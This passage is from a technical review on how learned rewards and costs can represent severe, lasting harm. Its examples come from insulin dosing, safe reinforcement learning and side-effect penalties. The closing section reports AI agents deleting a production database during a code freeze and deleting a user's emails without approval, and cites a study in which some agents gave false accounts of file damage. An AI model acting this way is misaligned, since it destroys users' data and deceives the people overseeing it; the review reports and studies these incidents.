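P × (error in glucose)² + c × R × (error in rate of change)²

The weights P and R depend on where the error falls on an error grid, and c sets how much the rate matters. In the main version, P is 10 when the forecast misses a low and 1 otherwise, while R is 0 for clinically harmless rate errors and 1 for the rest.

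In six people with type 2 diabetes, the share of clinically acceptable forecasts during hypoglycaemia rose from 41% to 65%, while the typical error over all readings rose only from 19.9 to 21.2 mg/dL. Penalising rate errors without the grid weights lowered the share to 35%, so the improvement came from the weights. But an older method, support vector regression, reached 69% without a special loss. Results varied widely between the six people, so the ranking of these methods is uncertain.

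De Bois and colleagues also tried giving no weight to errors in the value that the grid considers harmless. The share of acceptable forecasts during hypoglycaemia rose to 88%, but the typical error doubled to 40.7 mg/dL, and the forecasts became less accurate than repeating the last reading. They instead start from the most accurate model and reduce the weight on harmless errors by 10% at a time. They stop when the model meets a stated clinical standard, or give up when it does worse than repeating the last reading. This makes the trade-off explicit, though someone still has to set the standard.

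Two later methods also reduced dangerous errors. *FedGlu* (2024) uses a loss that emphasises low and high readings. It cut the typical error during hypoglycaemia by 52% and the share of missed highs and lows from 2.07% to 0.51%, but overall accuracy was slightly worse and more forecasts would have prompted unnecessary treatment. *Glycemic-Aware and Architecture-Agnostic Training Framework for Blood Glucose Forecasting* (Khamesian, Arefeen and colleagues, 2025) weights errors separately in the low, normal and high ranges. With one of its two network designs, errors in zone D of the Clarke grid, where the forecast misses a dangerous high or low, fell from 2.32% to 1.12%.

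Khamesian and colleagues chose these weights with a search that minimised ordinary squared error on held-out data, not by judging how harmful each error would be. For the same patients, errors on low readings received 1.4 times the weight of errors on high readings in the first network design and 2.7 times in the second. For one patient, the first design weighted highs three times as heavily as lows, while the second weighted lows more than twice as heavily as highs. Khamesian and colleagues acknowledge that squared error may not capture clinical usefulness and suggest using risk-weighted costs instead.

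The loss also averages the errors within each range before weighting them, which gives rare readings extra influence. If 4% of readings are low and 70% are normal, an error on one low reading counts 17.5 times as much as an error on one normal reading, even when all the weights are equal. The multiplier is larger for someone whose lows are rarer. This extra influence may help a network learn from scarce data, but it is unrelated to how much a low harms the person.

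Other researchers use error grids only to grade finished forecasts. *MetaboNet-Bench* and *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes* (2026) both use the Diabetes Technology Society's grid. The second paper focuses on the share of forecasts in the no-risk zone, a measure that treats mild and extreme errors as equally bad.

### Using strength of preference in the loss

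A forecaster can check its predictions against later readings, but a reward model has only the raters' answers. When raters also say how much better one record is, a designer can add that information in several ways. *Beyond Binary Preferences* describes three common methods, each of which modifies the Bradley-Terry loss by hand. For a fitted gap g between the better and the worse record, they are:

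| Method | Loss for one pair | Values for the strongest label | Fitted gap after 1,000 unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −log σ(g) | none | 5.2 |
| Weight | −w × log σ(g) | w = 3 | 6.2 |
| Margin | −log σ(g − m) | m = 3 | 7.8 |
| Soft label | −p × log σ(g) − (1 − p) × log σ(−g) | p = 0.95 | 2.9 |

The last column applies the same penalty as before, half the squared gap, to a single pair.

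A weight of 3 has the same effect as asking three times as many raters. A weight of 1,000 would only raise the gap to 11.4, because the fitted gap grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of answers. But weights help when the model can't match every rater's answers, because they determine which pairs it ranks correctly.

Soft labels train the model to predict 95% agreement for the strongest preferences. This keeps the reward gap finite but limits it to at most ln 19, about 2.9. Because the same limit applies to a coma and a clumsy paragraph, soft labels are the worst of the three approaches for severe harms.

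A margin makes the model keep widening the gap until it is well past m. With m = 1,000, the fitted gap in the same example would be about 995. A margin can therefore represent an extreme harm if someone already knows how extreme it is. The developers of the language model Llama 2 tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for labels from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* objects that such numbers are arbitrary and don't correspond to any model of how people assign labels. That criticism is fair for margins picked by intuition, but a designer who has asked raters about gambles can take the margin from their answers. It is simpler to add a squared-error term that pulls the gap towards the stated value, because a margin discourages only gaps that are too small.

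*Beyond Binary Preferences* proposes ordinal regression instead, which learns the boundaries between labels from the data. Suppose the boundary between "better" and "much better" is at a gap of 3. The model then predicts that a rater will choose "much better" with probability σ(g − 3), which is 73% for a gap of 4 and 99.9% for a gap of 10. Because the top label has no upper boundary, its probability saturates at large gaps, as it does in a plain comparison.

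The overall scale isn't fixed either. If the model places every answer between the right boundaries, multiplying all the rewards and boundaries by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. The researchers prevent this with a penalty on large boundaries, so the size of the largest gaps again depends on a penalty the designer chose.

Ordinal regression still improved on the standard loss. In one comparison, it reduced the number of wrongly ranked pairs from 433 to 282 and the wrong answer's average lead in those pairs from 3.83 to 0.50. Part of the drop in the average lead may reflect a smaller reward scale, since the penalty on the boundaries also limits the rewards. On held-out pairs, the model predicted the strength label to within one level 72.5% of the time, compared with at most 48.7% when boundaries were fitted to an already trained reward model.

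The researchers also shifted every strength label by one level, and scores on a standard benchmark barely changed (0.81 to 0.85, compared with 0.84 with clean labels). They present this as robustness to noise, but the benchmark tests only how the model ranks answers, not the severities it has learned.

Kaufmann and colleagues infer strength from other signals and use only its order. Their method, ResponseRank, sorts a group of comparisons from strongest to weakest and adds an anchor with a fixed strength of zero at the bottom. The model predicts that comparison i will come first with probability

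e^(gᵢ) / (1 + Σ e^(gⱼ))

where g is the reward gap in each comparison and the 1 comes from the anchor. It then predicts second place in the same way from those that remain, and so on. With only one comparison in the group, this reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Sorting a dataset of real text preferences by how many of four annotators agreed raised the score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. Sorting by stated preference strength ("clear" or "slight") added 0.6 points, which could be chance. Sorting by response time did not help, possibly because the recorded times included time spent on other questions. Agreement is a poor signal for telling the most severe harms apart, because annotators answer unanimously on all of them.

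### Safe and unsafe labels give the cost a zero point

Strength labels describe the gaps between records. A constrained objective, which keeps expected cost below a limit, also requires knowing where each record lies relative to that limit. Comparisons can't determine this, because shifting all the costs equally doesn't change them. If two nights have costs of 2 and 5, subtracting 6 from both leaves the predicted comparison between them unchanged but moves both from above a limit of zero to below it.

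One solution is to ask raters whether each record is safe. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, treat the answer as a comparison with an imaginary record exactly at the limit, which has a cost of zero. For a record with fitted cost C, the Bradley-Terry model then gives

P(safe) = σ(−C)

A safe label adds −log σ(−C) to the loss and pushes the cost C below zero, while an unsafe label adds −log σ(C) and pushes C above zero. Safe RLHF, a method for training language models, also uses such labels.

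*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses the labels "good", "normal" and "bad" to give language-model rewards an absolute scale. Its reward model predicts a probability for each rating on a fixed scale and is trained to put most of the probability in the range that matches the label. The labels raised average ranking accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.0 points, as one would expect, since they mainly describe an answer's absolute quality rather than its rank. But training pushes bad answers towards the lowest rating on the scale, so a catastrophic answer can get a similar rating to one that is merely poor.

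### PbCRL and heavy-tailed costs

Li and colleagues' preference-based constrained reinforcement learning (PbCRL) is the most direct attempt to correct underestimated harm in a learned cost. They argue that real safety costs are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few episodes have far higher costs than the rest, because accidents lead to further accidents. For example, a robot that hits one obstacle is likely to be in a bad position to avoid the next. The Bradley-Terry model recovers the order of the costs but tends to spread them symmetrically, so it underestimates the highest costs and lowers the average.

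Suppose the limit on average cost is 20, and a policy has nine episodes that cost 10 each and one that costs 150. Its average cost is 24, which breaks the limit. Relative to the limit, the true costs are −10 for each of the nine episodes and +130 for the other. A fitted model might score the nine at −2 each and the other at +5. These scores label and order all ten episodes correctly, but they average −1.3, so the policy appears safe.

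Quantile and LINEX losses don't solve this, because a limit on average cost requires the true average, which is 24 for these episodes, and neither loss estimates it. If underestimating cost is five times as bad as overestimating it, the best estimate under quantile loss is the 5/6 quantile, which is 10. LINEX with a = 0.1, reversed so that it penalizes underestimates more heavily, gives 127.

PbCRL changes the loss for unsafe records to

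−log σ(C − δ)

where δ is a positive offset. Li and colleagues call the region between 0 and δ a dead zone, because the model has to push unsafe records beyond it. This is the margin loss again, applied to a comparison with the limit. The slope of the loss shows how hard each version pushes:

standard: −σ(−C), dead zone: −σ(δ − C)

With δ = 1, a record at C = 1 gets a push of 0.50 instead of 0.27, and a record at C = 5 gets 0.018 instead of 0.007. The dead-zone push is always larger, but it also shrinks as C grows.

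Li and colleagues prove that if both versions start from the same scores and use the same learning rate, every unsafe record ends up with a higher cost under the dead-zone loss. They conclude that the fitted distribution has a heavier right tail. The proof supports only a weak form of that conclusion, because raising every unsafe score by the same amount would also satisfy the proven result. The proof also treats each record's score as a separate number, but in a real network all the scores depend on the same weights.

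PbCRL also includes a variance term that rewards the model for spreading out its costs, which gives the policy clearer signals during training. In the Goal task, the term raised the final return from 20.7 to 23.4 without changing the final cost. While the policy trains, PbCRL collects new labels and adjusts δ until the predicted share of unsafe records matches the share that raters label unsafe.

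The main tests use simulated robots that must reach a target (Goal), push a box to it (Push) or press the right button (Button). Each collision adds 1 to the cost. The table gives the true average cost per episode, with the return in parentheses.

| Task and limit | Standard Bradley-Terry cost | PbCRL | Policy trained on the true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 27.0 (24.3) | 18.5 (23.4) | 20.7 (23.5) |
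| Push, 35 | 41.9 (4.1) | 34.9 (3.2) | 36.2 (4.8) |
| Button, 40 | 50.8 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) | 38.3 (9.0) |

In Goal, the standard model's learned cost averaged 0.12, almost exactly at its limit of zero, while the true cost was 35% over its limit. Checking the model's accuracy would not have revealed the problem. In Button, the standard model was 82% accurate and PbCRL 80%, but only PbCRL's policy stayed within the limit. PbCRL's return was also close to that of the policy trained on the true cost in Goal and Button, though in Push it was a third lower.

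### Does the dead zone measure severity?

These results show that PbCRL reduces underestimation in the tested tasks, but not that it learns how bad the worst episodes are. The offset δ is the same for every unsafe record, so a night when glucose briefly dips to 53 mg/dL is treated the same as a night that ends in a coma. The comparisons can still rank the coma as worse, but they saturate, as comparisons usually do.

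The effect of δ fits this reading. Li and colleagues tried four values:

| Offset δ | Goal: cost (limit 20) | Goal: return | Push: cost (limit 35) | Push: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.1 | 24.6 | 42.5 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 27.5 | 24.8 | 40.3 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 18.5 | 23.4 | 34.9 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 22.5 | 30.9 | 3.0 |

Cost falls steadily as the offset grows, and the loss does not indicate when the estimate becomes accurate. At δ = 2 the policy is over-cautious, and the fitted cost distribution is further from the true one than at δ = 1. Li and colleagues could identify 1 as the best value because they knew the true costs. With real raters, a designer could rely only on the share of unsafe labels, which measures how often harm occurs but not how severe it is.

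Labels collected during training also matter a great deal. Without them, PbCRL exceeded the limit in both tasks where the researchers tested this, with costs of 22.7 in Goal and 37.5 in Push. Something besides heavy tails, the proposed explanation, must also contribute to the standard model's violations. Li and colleagues report that in one driving task its policy broke the limit even though its cost distribution was about as close to the truth as PbCRL's.

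They compare the offset with a simpler remedy, training the standard model against a stricter limit. The stricter limit lowered the true cost but gave a worse trade-off between cost and return. They add that in practice nobody would know the true limit, because it is implicit in the labels. That objection also applies to δ, since a designer could tune either one until the policy produces an acceptable share of unsafe records.

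The conditions were also favourable, because Li and colleagues generated the robot labels from the true costs, without errors, and sampled most of the records from an agent that had trained on those costs. When they made 10% of the preference labels wrong, PbCRL's cost distribution in Goal was still clearly closer to the truth than the standard model's, but at 30% it was slightly further away.

Insulin dosing would be harder because severe harm is rare. In the robot tasks, the policies operate near the limit, so unsafe episodes are common and raising all their scores changes the average noticeably. Hypoglycaemic comas among young users of closed-loop systems occur about once in 59,000 days, so raising the score of each such day by one point would change the average daily cost by less than 0.00002. A high cost in the robot tasks is also the sum of many collisions worth 1 each, which a model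 can learn to add up from ordinary episodes. A coma is a different kind of event, and a model can't learn how bad it is from any number of brief dips in blood glucose.

Setting the size of the penalty for such harms still requires questions such as choices between gambles. An offset can still provide a modest correction if new labels show that the model keeps underestimating risk.

### Counting the same harm twice

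Each of these methods makes the policy more cautious, so combining them can easily make it too cautious. A pessimistic estimate makes sense when the next step ignores the estimate's uncertainty. If the objective already accounts for that uncertainty and penalizes harm by the right amount, a pessimistic estimate penalizes the same harm twice.

In the glucose example, suppose the dosing algorithm is programmed with the forecast's standard deviation of 20 mg/dL and counts each mg/dL below the target as five times the harm of each mg/dL above it. Given an unbiased forecast, it will aim for about 19 mg/dL above the target. If someone has already lowered the forecast by that amount, the patient's glucose will average about 39 mg/dL above the target.

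| Approach | Average above target (mg/dL) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| No allowance for asymmetry | 0 | 47.9 |
| Counted once | 19 | 30.0 |
| Counted twice | 39 | 39.9 |

Counting the asymmetry twice loses more than half of the benefit. The resulting doses would be optimal for someone who thought lows were 37 times as bad as highs, although everyone involved had agreed they were five times as bad.

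The same thing happens with rare events. In the earlier gamble, avoiding a 0.5% risk of a severe episode was worth 10 extra hours at 250 mg/dL. A designer who doubles the estimated risk "to be safe" will accept 20 hours, as if the episode were twice as bad. Cautious raters can have the same effect without anyone noticing. If they label borderline nights unsafe to leave a margin, and the designer then adds an offset and tightens the limit, the policy ends up with three safety margins for the same risk.

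Too much caution can make a policy perform worse. Li and colleagues also tested RLSF, a method whose learned costs were far too high. In Goal, its policy kept the true cost at 8.2, well below the limit of 20, but earned a return of only 5.8, compared with 23.4 for PbCRL. A dosing policy with the same fault would withhold insulin that its users need.

Some pessimism can still be justified when the objective weights harm correctly, because a search over many policies tends to favour those whose harm the model underestimates. The chosen policy is therefore usually more dangerous than it looks. The correction should depend on how large the model's errors are on new records from that policy. The relative weight of lows and highs is a separate matter and belongs in the objective, where it is applied once and anyone can check it.

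## Representing damage that cannot be undone

An objective can penalize each moment of harm correctly and still leave out how long the harm lasts. Suppose repeated lows take away a person's warning symptoms. In round figures, suppose a person with normal awareness has a 1% chance of a severe episode each month, and impaired awareness makes this six times as likely, as Berry and colleagues estimate. If a severe episode is as bad as 2,000 hours at 250 mg/dL, as in the earlier gamble, the extra 5% risk adds expected harm equivalent to 0.05 × 2,000, or 100 hours at 250 mg/dL, for every month the impairment lasts.

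That is about 0.0114 hours per five-minute step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a harm one day away keeps only about 6% of its weight, and the discounted total cannot exceed 0.0114 / (1 − 0.99), or 1.14 hours.

| How long awareness is impaired | Full cost (hours at 250) | Discounted cost (hours at 250) |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 3.3 | 1.08 |
| Three months | 300 | 1.14 |
| 20 years | 24,000 | 1.14 |

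Under this objective, losing warning symptoms for 20 years is barely worse than losing them for a day. A larger penalty per step would not change this, because it multiplies every row by the same factor. A discount factor much closer to 1 would help, but learning would be slow and unstable because the algorithm would have to identify which of millions of earlier doses caused each outcome.

### How large the penalty for death must be

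Death is the simplest lasting harm, but a penalty at each step can make dying score better than living. Suppose every step of ordinary life with diabetes carries a penalty of 3, because glucose is never perfect. With a discount factor of 0.99, living on is worth −3 / (1 − 0.99), or −300. If the simulation stops when the patient dies and no further penalties follow, dying at once is worth 0, so the best policy under this objective is an immediate fatal overdose.

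The usual remedy is a one-off penalty K at death. Suppose death comes H steps after the fatal dose, and those steps cost nothing because the overdose first brings a high reading down to the ideal level. The fatal dose then scores −γᴴK, which is worse than living on only if

γᴴ × K > 300, so K > 300 / γᴴ

K must exceed 300 if death is instant, 486 if it takes four hours and about 5,400 if it takes a day.

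Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive the general condition. Instead of a single payment, they charge C at every step after the failure, forever, which adds up to C / (1 − γ). The charge must satisfy

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step, and H* is the largest number of steps between the point of no return and the failure itself. With rewards between −3 and 0, this gives the same answer as above. The condition comes from comparing the best possible path that ends in failure with the worst possible path that avoids it.

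The point of no return matters because a penalty applied only at the failure comes too late to guide the decision that caused it. Thomas and colleagues call a state *irrecoverable* if it is not yet a failure but every possible sequence of actions leads to one. Their example is a car going too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. A person who is asleep and alone after injecting a large overdose of insulin may already be in an irrecoverable state while their glucose is still 110 mg/dL.

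*ROSARL* (2023) looks for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy minimise the chance of ending in an unsafe state. In one small example, the agent enters the unsafe state to avoid the negative reward for waiting in another state, unless the penalty exceeds 2. The penalty needed also depends on the size of the environment, so a penalty that worked in one simulator may be too small in another.

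### Penalties in published glucose controllers

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* uses the negative of Magni's risk as its reward, so a policy could increase its total reward by pushing glucose to a level that ends the simulation. To prevent this, the reward includes a penalty of 100,000 if glucose falls below 10 mg/dL or rises above 1,000 mg/dL.

By the condition above, a penalty of 100,000 is large enough as long as death follows the point of no return within about seven and a half hours. With the constants that satisfy Magni's 2007 conditions, the risk is highest within the allowed range at 10 mg/dL, where it is about 402 per step, so staying there forever would be worth about −40,200. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* takes four hours as the longest time that insulin stays active.

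In a test on six virtual patients, the penalty cut the share of runs with a catastrophic failure, meaning glucose below 5 mg/dL, from 4.2% to 0.2%. The remaining failures are unsurprising because the condition assumes that every action has one certain outcome and that training finds the best policy, but the virtual patients ate at random times and their sensors were noisy.

When the researchers adapted a trained policy to a new patient, they replaced the penalty for death with a bonus of 100 added to every reward. Adding a constant doesn't change which policy is best in a process that never ends, but here the rewards stop when the patient dies. With an average risk of about 7 and a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that kills the patient loses (100 − 7) / (1 − 0.99), or 9,300, in future reward. The effective penalty for death therefore fell from 100,000 to about 9,300. The researchers chose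 both numbers because they made training work, not to represent how bad death is.

*An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stops the simulation much earlier. If glucose goes below 70 mg/dL or above 200, it subtracts 100 and ends the episode, labeling these events "hypoglycemic death" and "hyperglycemic death". A reading of 201 is a mild high that many people with diabetes have after lunch, so this design discards the asymmetry. The policy also gets no training below 70 mg/dL, where it would need to stop a mild low from becoming severe.

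Neither penalty covers damage that a person survives. A virtual patient who spends eight hours at 25 mg/dL and then eats returns to normal, because the simulator has no variable for brain injury. Magni's risk totals about 15,700 over those eight hours, roughly the same as over eight days of ordinary control. None of the comatose patients whom Barbara and colleagues traced recovered well from low blood sugar that lasted that long.

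### Why an infinite penalty fails

An infinite penalty for an irreversible harm cannot rank actions that all carry some risk of that harm, though designers don't have to choose a number for it. Suppose one dose of insulin has a 1 in 10 chance of killing the patient and another has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. Both have an expected return of minus infinity. So does withholding insulin, since ketoacidosis can also kill the patient.

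A very large finite penalty restores the ranking but outweighs almost everything else in the policy's decisions. A policy that meets *ROSARL*'s definition of safety would allow any amount of blindness or kidney failure to lower the risk of death by one in a billion. Few patients would choose that tradeoff, and doctors don't practise that way.

Planning for the worst case can also make an agent too cautious. Thomas and colleagues prove that their algorithm avoids failures if its model lists every state that could follow an action and the policy assumes the worst of them. In situations far from its training data, such a model has to list so many states that every action may count as unsafe. In their experiments, they used the average across several models instead, because assuming the worst was too conservative and hampered exploration.

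Large penalties also disturb training, since one rare event can outweigh everything else the algorithm has learned. The glucose researchers found that returns became more consistent once they removed theirs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) spreads the penalty out by charging for predicted risk at every step:

r̂ = r − λ × p(unsafe | s, a)

where p is the predicted chance that action a in state s leads to an unsafe state. The charge then falls on the dose that creates the danger. It depends on good predictions of rare events, however, and λ still needs a value.

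Any finite penalty for death implies a risk of death that is acceptable in exchange for a given gain, and this risk is worth calculating. The 2020 controller has a median glucose risk of 6.5 per step. A dose that lowered this to 5.5 from then on would gain 1 / (1 − 0.99), or 100 points. With a penalty of 100,000, the dose raises the expected reward whenever its immediate risk of death is below 1 in 1,000, although nearly two thirds of the gain comes from slightly better glucose over the next eight hours. This is a terrible trade, even though the penalty looks enormous. A designer should set the penalty by asking people which gambles they would accept, or else limit how often deaths may occur.

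### Putting the damage into the state

The state can include the damage itself. For warning symptoms, a simple model needs two variables. Let w be the person's current awareness of lows, from 0 to 1, and let m be the highest level to which it could still recover. After each step,

w′ = w + ρ(m − w) − a × low

m′ = m − b × low

where *low* is 1 if glucose was below 54 mg/dL during the step and 0 otherwise, and neither variable can fall below 0. The constant ρ sets the speed of recovery, a sets how much each low blunts awareness, and b sets how much of the loss is permanent. If b is zero, avoiding lows eventually restores everything. If b is positive, the damage is only partly reversible, as it seems to be in people with long-standing diabetes.

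With w in the state, the simulator can make a person with poor awareness less likely to treat a low, and the policy can learn to dose that person more cautiously. But the discount factor still gives almost no weight to consequences beyond the first day or two. The designer therefore has to calculate the full future loss L separately, using a discount rate suited to a human lifetime, and apply it as a penalty when the damage occurs. In the example at the start, losing awareness for 20 years has an L of 24,000.

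Applying a penalty of (1 − γ) × L at every step for as long as the damage lasts has the same effect. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 240 per step, compared with 0.0114 for the harm that actually occurs in those five minutes, and this inflation cancels the discounting. The penalty stops if the person recovers, so the policy also has an incentive to restore lost awareness.

L already includes future severe episodes, so a reward that also penalises those episodes when they happen counts them twice. At a discount factor of 0.99, the overlap is about one hour in 24,000 and hardly matters. At a factor closer to 1, the overlap could double the penalty.

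This approach is the most direct when doctors know what the damage is, but someone has to supply ρ, a and b, and the studies of recovering awareness were small. Glucose records also don't show awareness, so a dosing system would need a questionnaire or an estimate based on how the person responded to earlier lows. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a less demanding version, calculating the reward from predicted glucose over the next two hours. This accounts for insulin that has yet to act, but not for anything that lasts for years.

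### What a reward cannot express

Leaving something out of the state can make a requirement impossible to write as a reward at all. Suppose a person with high glucose at bedtime can take a correction dose at nine o'clock or at midnight. Either dose works, taking both causes a dangerous low, and taking neither leaves glucose high all night. If the state contains only the time, the return is the sum of a reward for the choice at nine and a reward for the choice at midnight. Whatever those rewards are,

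V(nine only) + V(midnight only) = V(both) + V(neither)

so the two good plans can't both score higher than the two bad ones. Adding the amount of insulin still active to the state solves the problem, because the reward for a midnight dose can then depend on the earlier one.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward. This holds for several ways of specifying a task, including a list of acceptable policies and a ranking of whole histories. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, so it can't penalise a third severe episode more than the first unless the state includes a count of episodes.

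Some safety requirements concern what could happen rather than what did, such as "never enter a state from which the patient cannot recover without help." A designer who knows exactly how the patient's body responds can identify those states and penalize each one. But the set of such states changes when the patient becomes more sensitive to insulin or starts living alone. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed in 2023 that no single ordinary reward function can express such requirements across different environments, so the objective has to include a calculation of what can still happen from a given state.

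### States from which a bad end is unavoidable

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) makes that calculation for patients in intensive care. A *medical dead-end* is a state in which the patient will die whatever treatment follows.

To find dead-ends, they use a separate reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, without discounting. The best achievable return Q_D(s, a) is then minus the lowest probability of death that any later treatment could achieve after treatment a. If it is −1 for every treatment, the state is a dead-end. They then limit how often a policy may choose each treatment:

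P(a | s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

If a treatment leaves at least a 30% chance of death, the policy may choose it at most 70% of the time, which is a weak limit when a safer treatment is available. The limits can also be impossible to meet. If a patient has only two options and each carries a 90% risk, the policy may choose each one at most 10% of the time, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%. The method is therefore better at ruling out clearly dangerous treatments than at choosing among the rest.

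Fatemi and colleagues applied their method to records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They found evidence of dead-ends and of differences between the treatments the method classed as secure and those that doctors gave. Such records can't show what an untried treatment would have done. If doctors stopped treating everyone in a certain condition, that condition would look like a dead-end even if some of the patients could have survived. Many of the deaths among Barbara and colleagues' patients involved decisions to limit treatment, so a model trained on those patients' records could learn the doctors' pessimism.

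For insulin, the set of dead-ends also depends on whether anyone is nearby to help. The 2020 glucose simulations left out the sugar that people eat when they feel low, so they overestimate the number of dead-ends. A simulation that assumes prompt treatment underestimates it for someone who lives alone and no longer notices when their blood sugar is low. The method distinguishes only death from survival, so a designer would have to add permanent brain injury to the outcomes it treats as bad.

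### Penalising lost possibilities

Designers can't name every lasting harm in advance. An alternative is to penalise any action that leaves fewer states within reach. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed this in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. Let R(x, y) be close to 1 if the agent can get from state x to state y quickly, and 0 if it can't get there at all. The penalty in state s is the average loss of reachability compared with a baseline state b:

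d(s) = average over all y of max(R(b, y) − R(s, y), 0)

Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so it incurs a penalty although nobody mentioned vases.

Most of the problems come from the choice of baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything irreversibly. If it is the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing since the start, the agent may achieve its goal and then undo the benefits to bring the world closer to that state. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only.

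A baseline of doing nothing since the start is unsuitable for insulin, because a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin dies, and no other states can be reached after death. Compared with that baseline, a policy that causes brain injury removes no options and incurs no penalty. The stepwise version avoids this problem, but its designer has to simulate far enough ahead to capture the delayed effects of skipping one dose.

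A plain average also treats all states as equally worth reaching. A treatment that prevents all future comas makes those states unreachable, so it is penalized for a benefit. Weighting states by how much people value them fixes this, but it requires the human judgements the method was supposed to avoid.

*Attainable utility preservation*, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses goals instead of states. It penalises the average change in how well the agent could achieve each of a set of auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing. In its original form it penalises gains as well as losses, because one aim was to stop agents from acquiring power. That rule would penalise a dosing policy for restoring a person's warning symptoms.

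A version for lasting harm would count only losses and use goals that matter to the patient. Suppose, with invented figures, that losing awareness lowers a person's ability to sleep alone safely from 0.9 to 0.5, to drive from 0.9 to 0.3 and to work from 0.9 to 0.8. The average loss is 0.37. Someone still has to decide how many hours at 250 mg/dL that loss equals, but patients can probably answer questions about giving up driving more easily than questions about reachable states. This approach is most useful as a check for harms the designer forgot. When the designer already knows about a harm, including it in the state is more precise.

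### The value of waiting

Irreversible damage also changes when it is best to act. Suppose a treatment brings a benefit of 10, but one patient in five is vulnerable and loses 5 in each of the next eight periods. Treating everyone now is worth

10 − 0.2 × 5 × 8 = 2

Suppose also that waiting costs 2 and reveals who is vulnerable. A vulnerable patient would end up at 10 − 40, or −30, so the doctor treats only the other four in five:

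0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6

Waiting is three times as good because of how long the damage lasts. If it lasted only one period, a vulnerable patient would still gain 5 from treatment. The doctor would therefore treat everyone regardless of the test result, and the test would be worthless.

| Damage lasts | Treat now | Wait, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 9 | 8 |
| 2 periods | 8 | 6 |
| 4 periods | 6 | 6 |
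| 8 periods | 2 | 6 |

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area whose future value was uncertain. They showed that the prospect of learning more lowers the net benefit of developing it now, even for a decision-maker who is not risk-averse. In the same year, Claude Henry showed that people who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible commitments too readily. In the example, the average result of treating now is 2, which looks acceptable to anyone who compares it only with never treating.

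An algorithm that plans ahead will account for the value of waiting if its model includes both the lasting loss and the information that waiting brings. Adding a bonus for keeping options open would then count the same benefit twice. But a reward model trained on raters' choices may favor acting too soon. In four cases out of five, treating at once ends at 10 and waiting ends at 8, so raters who compare outcomes will prefer the hasty decision 80% of the time. This is a further reason to ask raters about the decision as well as the result.

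Insulin suits the argument well because nobody can remove a unit after it is injected, but a unit held back can still be given half an hour later. When a meal's size is uncertain, giving part of the dose now allows the rest to be decided after the next few readings. Waiting also has to be fairly harmless, and in the example it is the better choice only while its penalty is less than 6. For someone with ketones building up, the delay itself does damage that may be irreversible.

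### Software agents and irreversible actions

Language models that act through software tools face similar choices when they delete files, send messages or make payments. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that an early irreversible action limits which corrections are possible later, so its harm includes everything that follows from it.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reviews two well-known incidents. An agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze. Another agent, OpenClaw, deleted the emails of a safety director at Meta. She attributed this to the agent losing her instruction to wait for approval when it summarised its conversation history. If she was right, the agent's state no longer included the information that made the deletion wrong when it acted.

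*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 207 reported incidents and exploits involving file damage. Among reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, acknowledged the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%. People tend to report striking failures, so these shares may not hold for ordinary use.

Common tests of agents do little to discourage such actions. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), the benchmarks it reviews count a payment, deletion or external message as correct if it completes the task, even if the information that justified it later proves outdated. A developer who trained on those scores would make the same mistake as a glucose simulation that ends at death without a penalty.

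A score shouldn't drop to its minimum as soon as something irreversible happens, because the agent would then have no reason to limit further damage. If files are permanently lost, the rating guide in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) still gives credit for documenting the loss, telling the user, preventing a repeat and securing what remains.

Developers also give their models written guidance. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, told them to minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and to prefer approaches that are easy to reverse. It also told them to consider backing up data or doing a dry run before an irreversible step. A backup makes the damage reversible rather than assigning a value to it. This is usually inexpensive for data but rarely possible in medicine.

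OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the spec in October 2026, organised around five values, including harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the section on side effects moved from the root level, which users and developers can't override, to the user level, which they can. This may change little in practice, because users could already authorise particular side effects. The new version also has a root-level rule that models should treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation or test. Mowshowitz argues that the rule should cover all effects, including intended ones.

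Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lists the severity and reversibility of a harm among the factors to weigh. It advises particular caution before destructive actions. The reason it gives, which is essentially the argument of Arrow, Fisher and Henry, is that a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile at that point.

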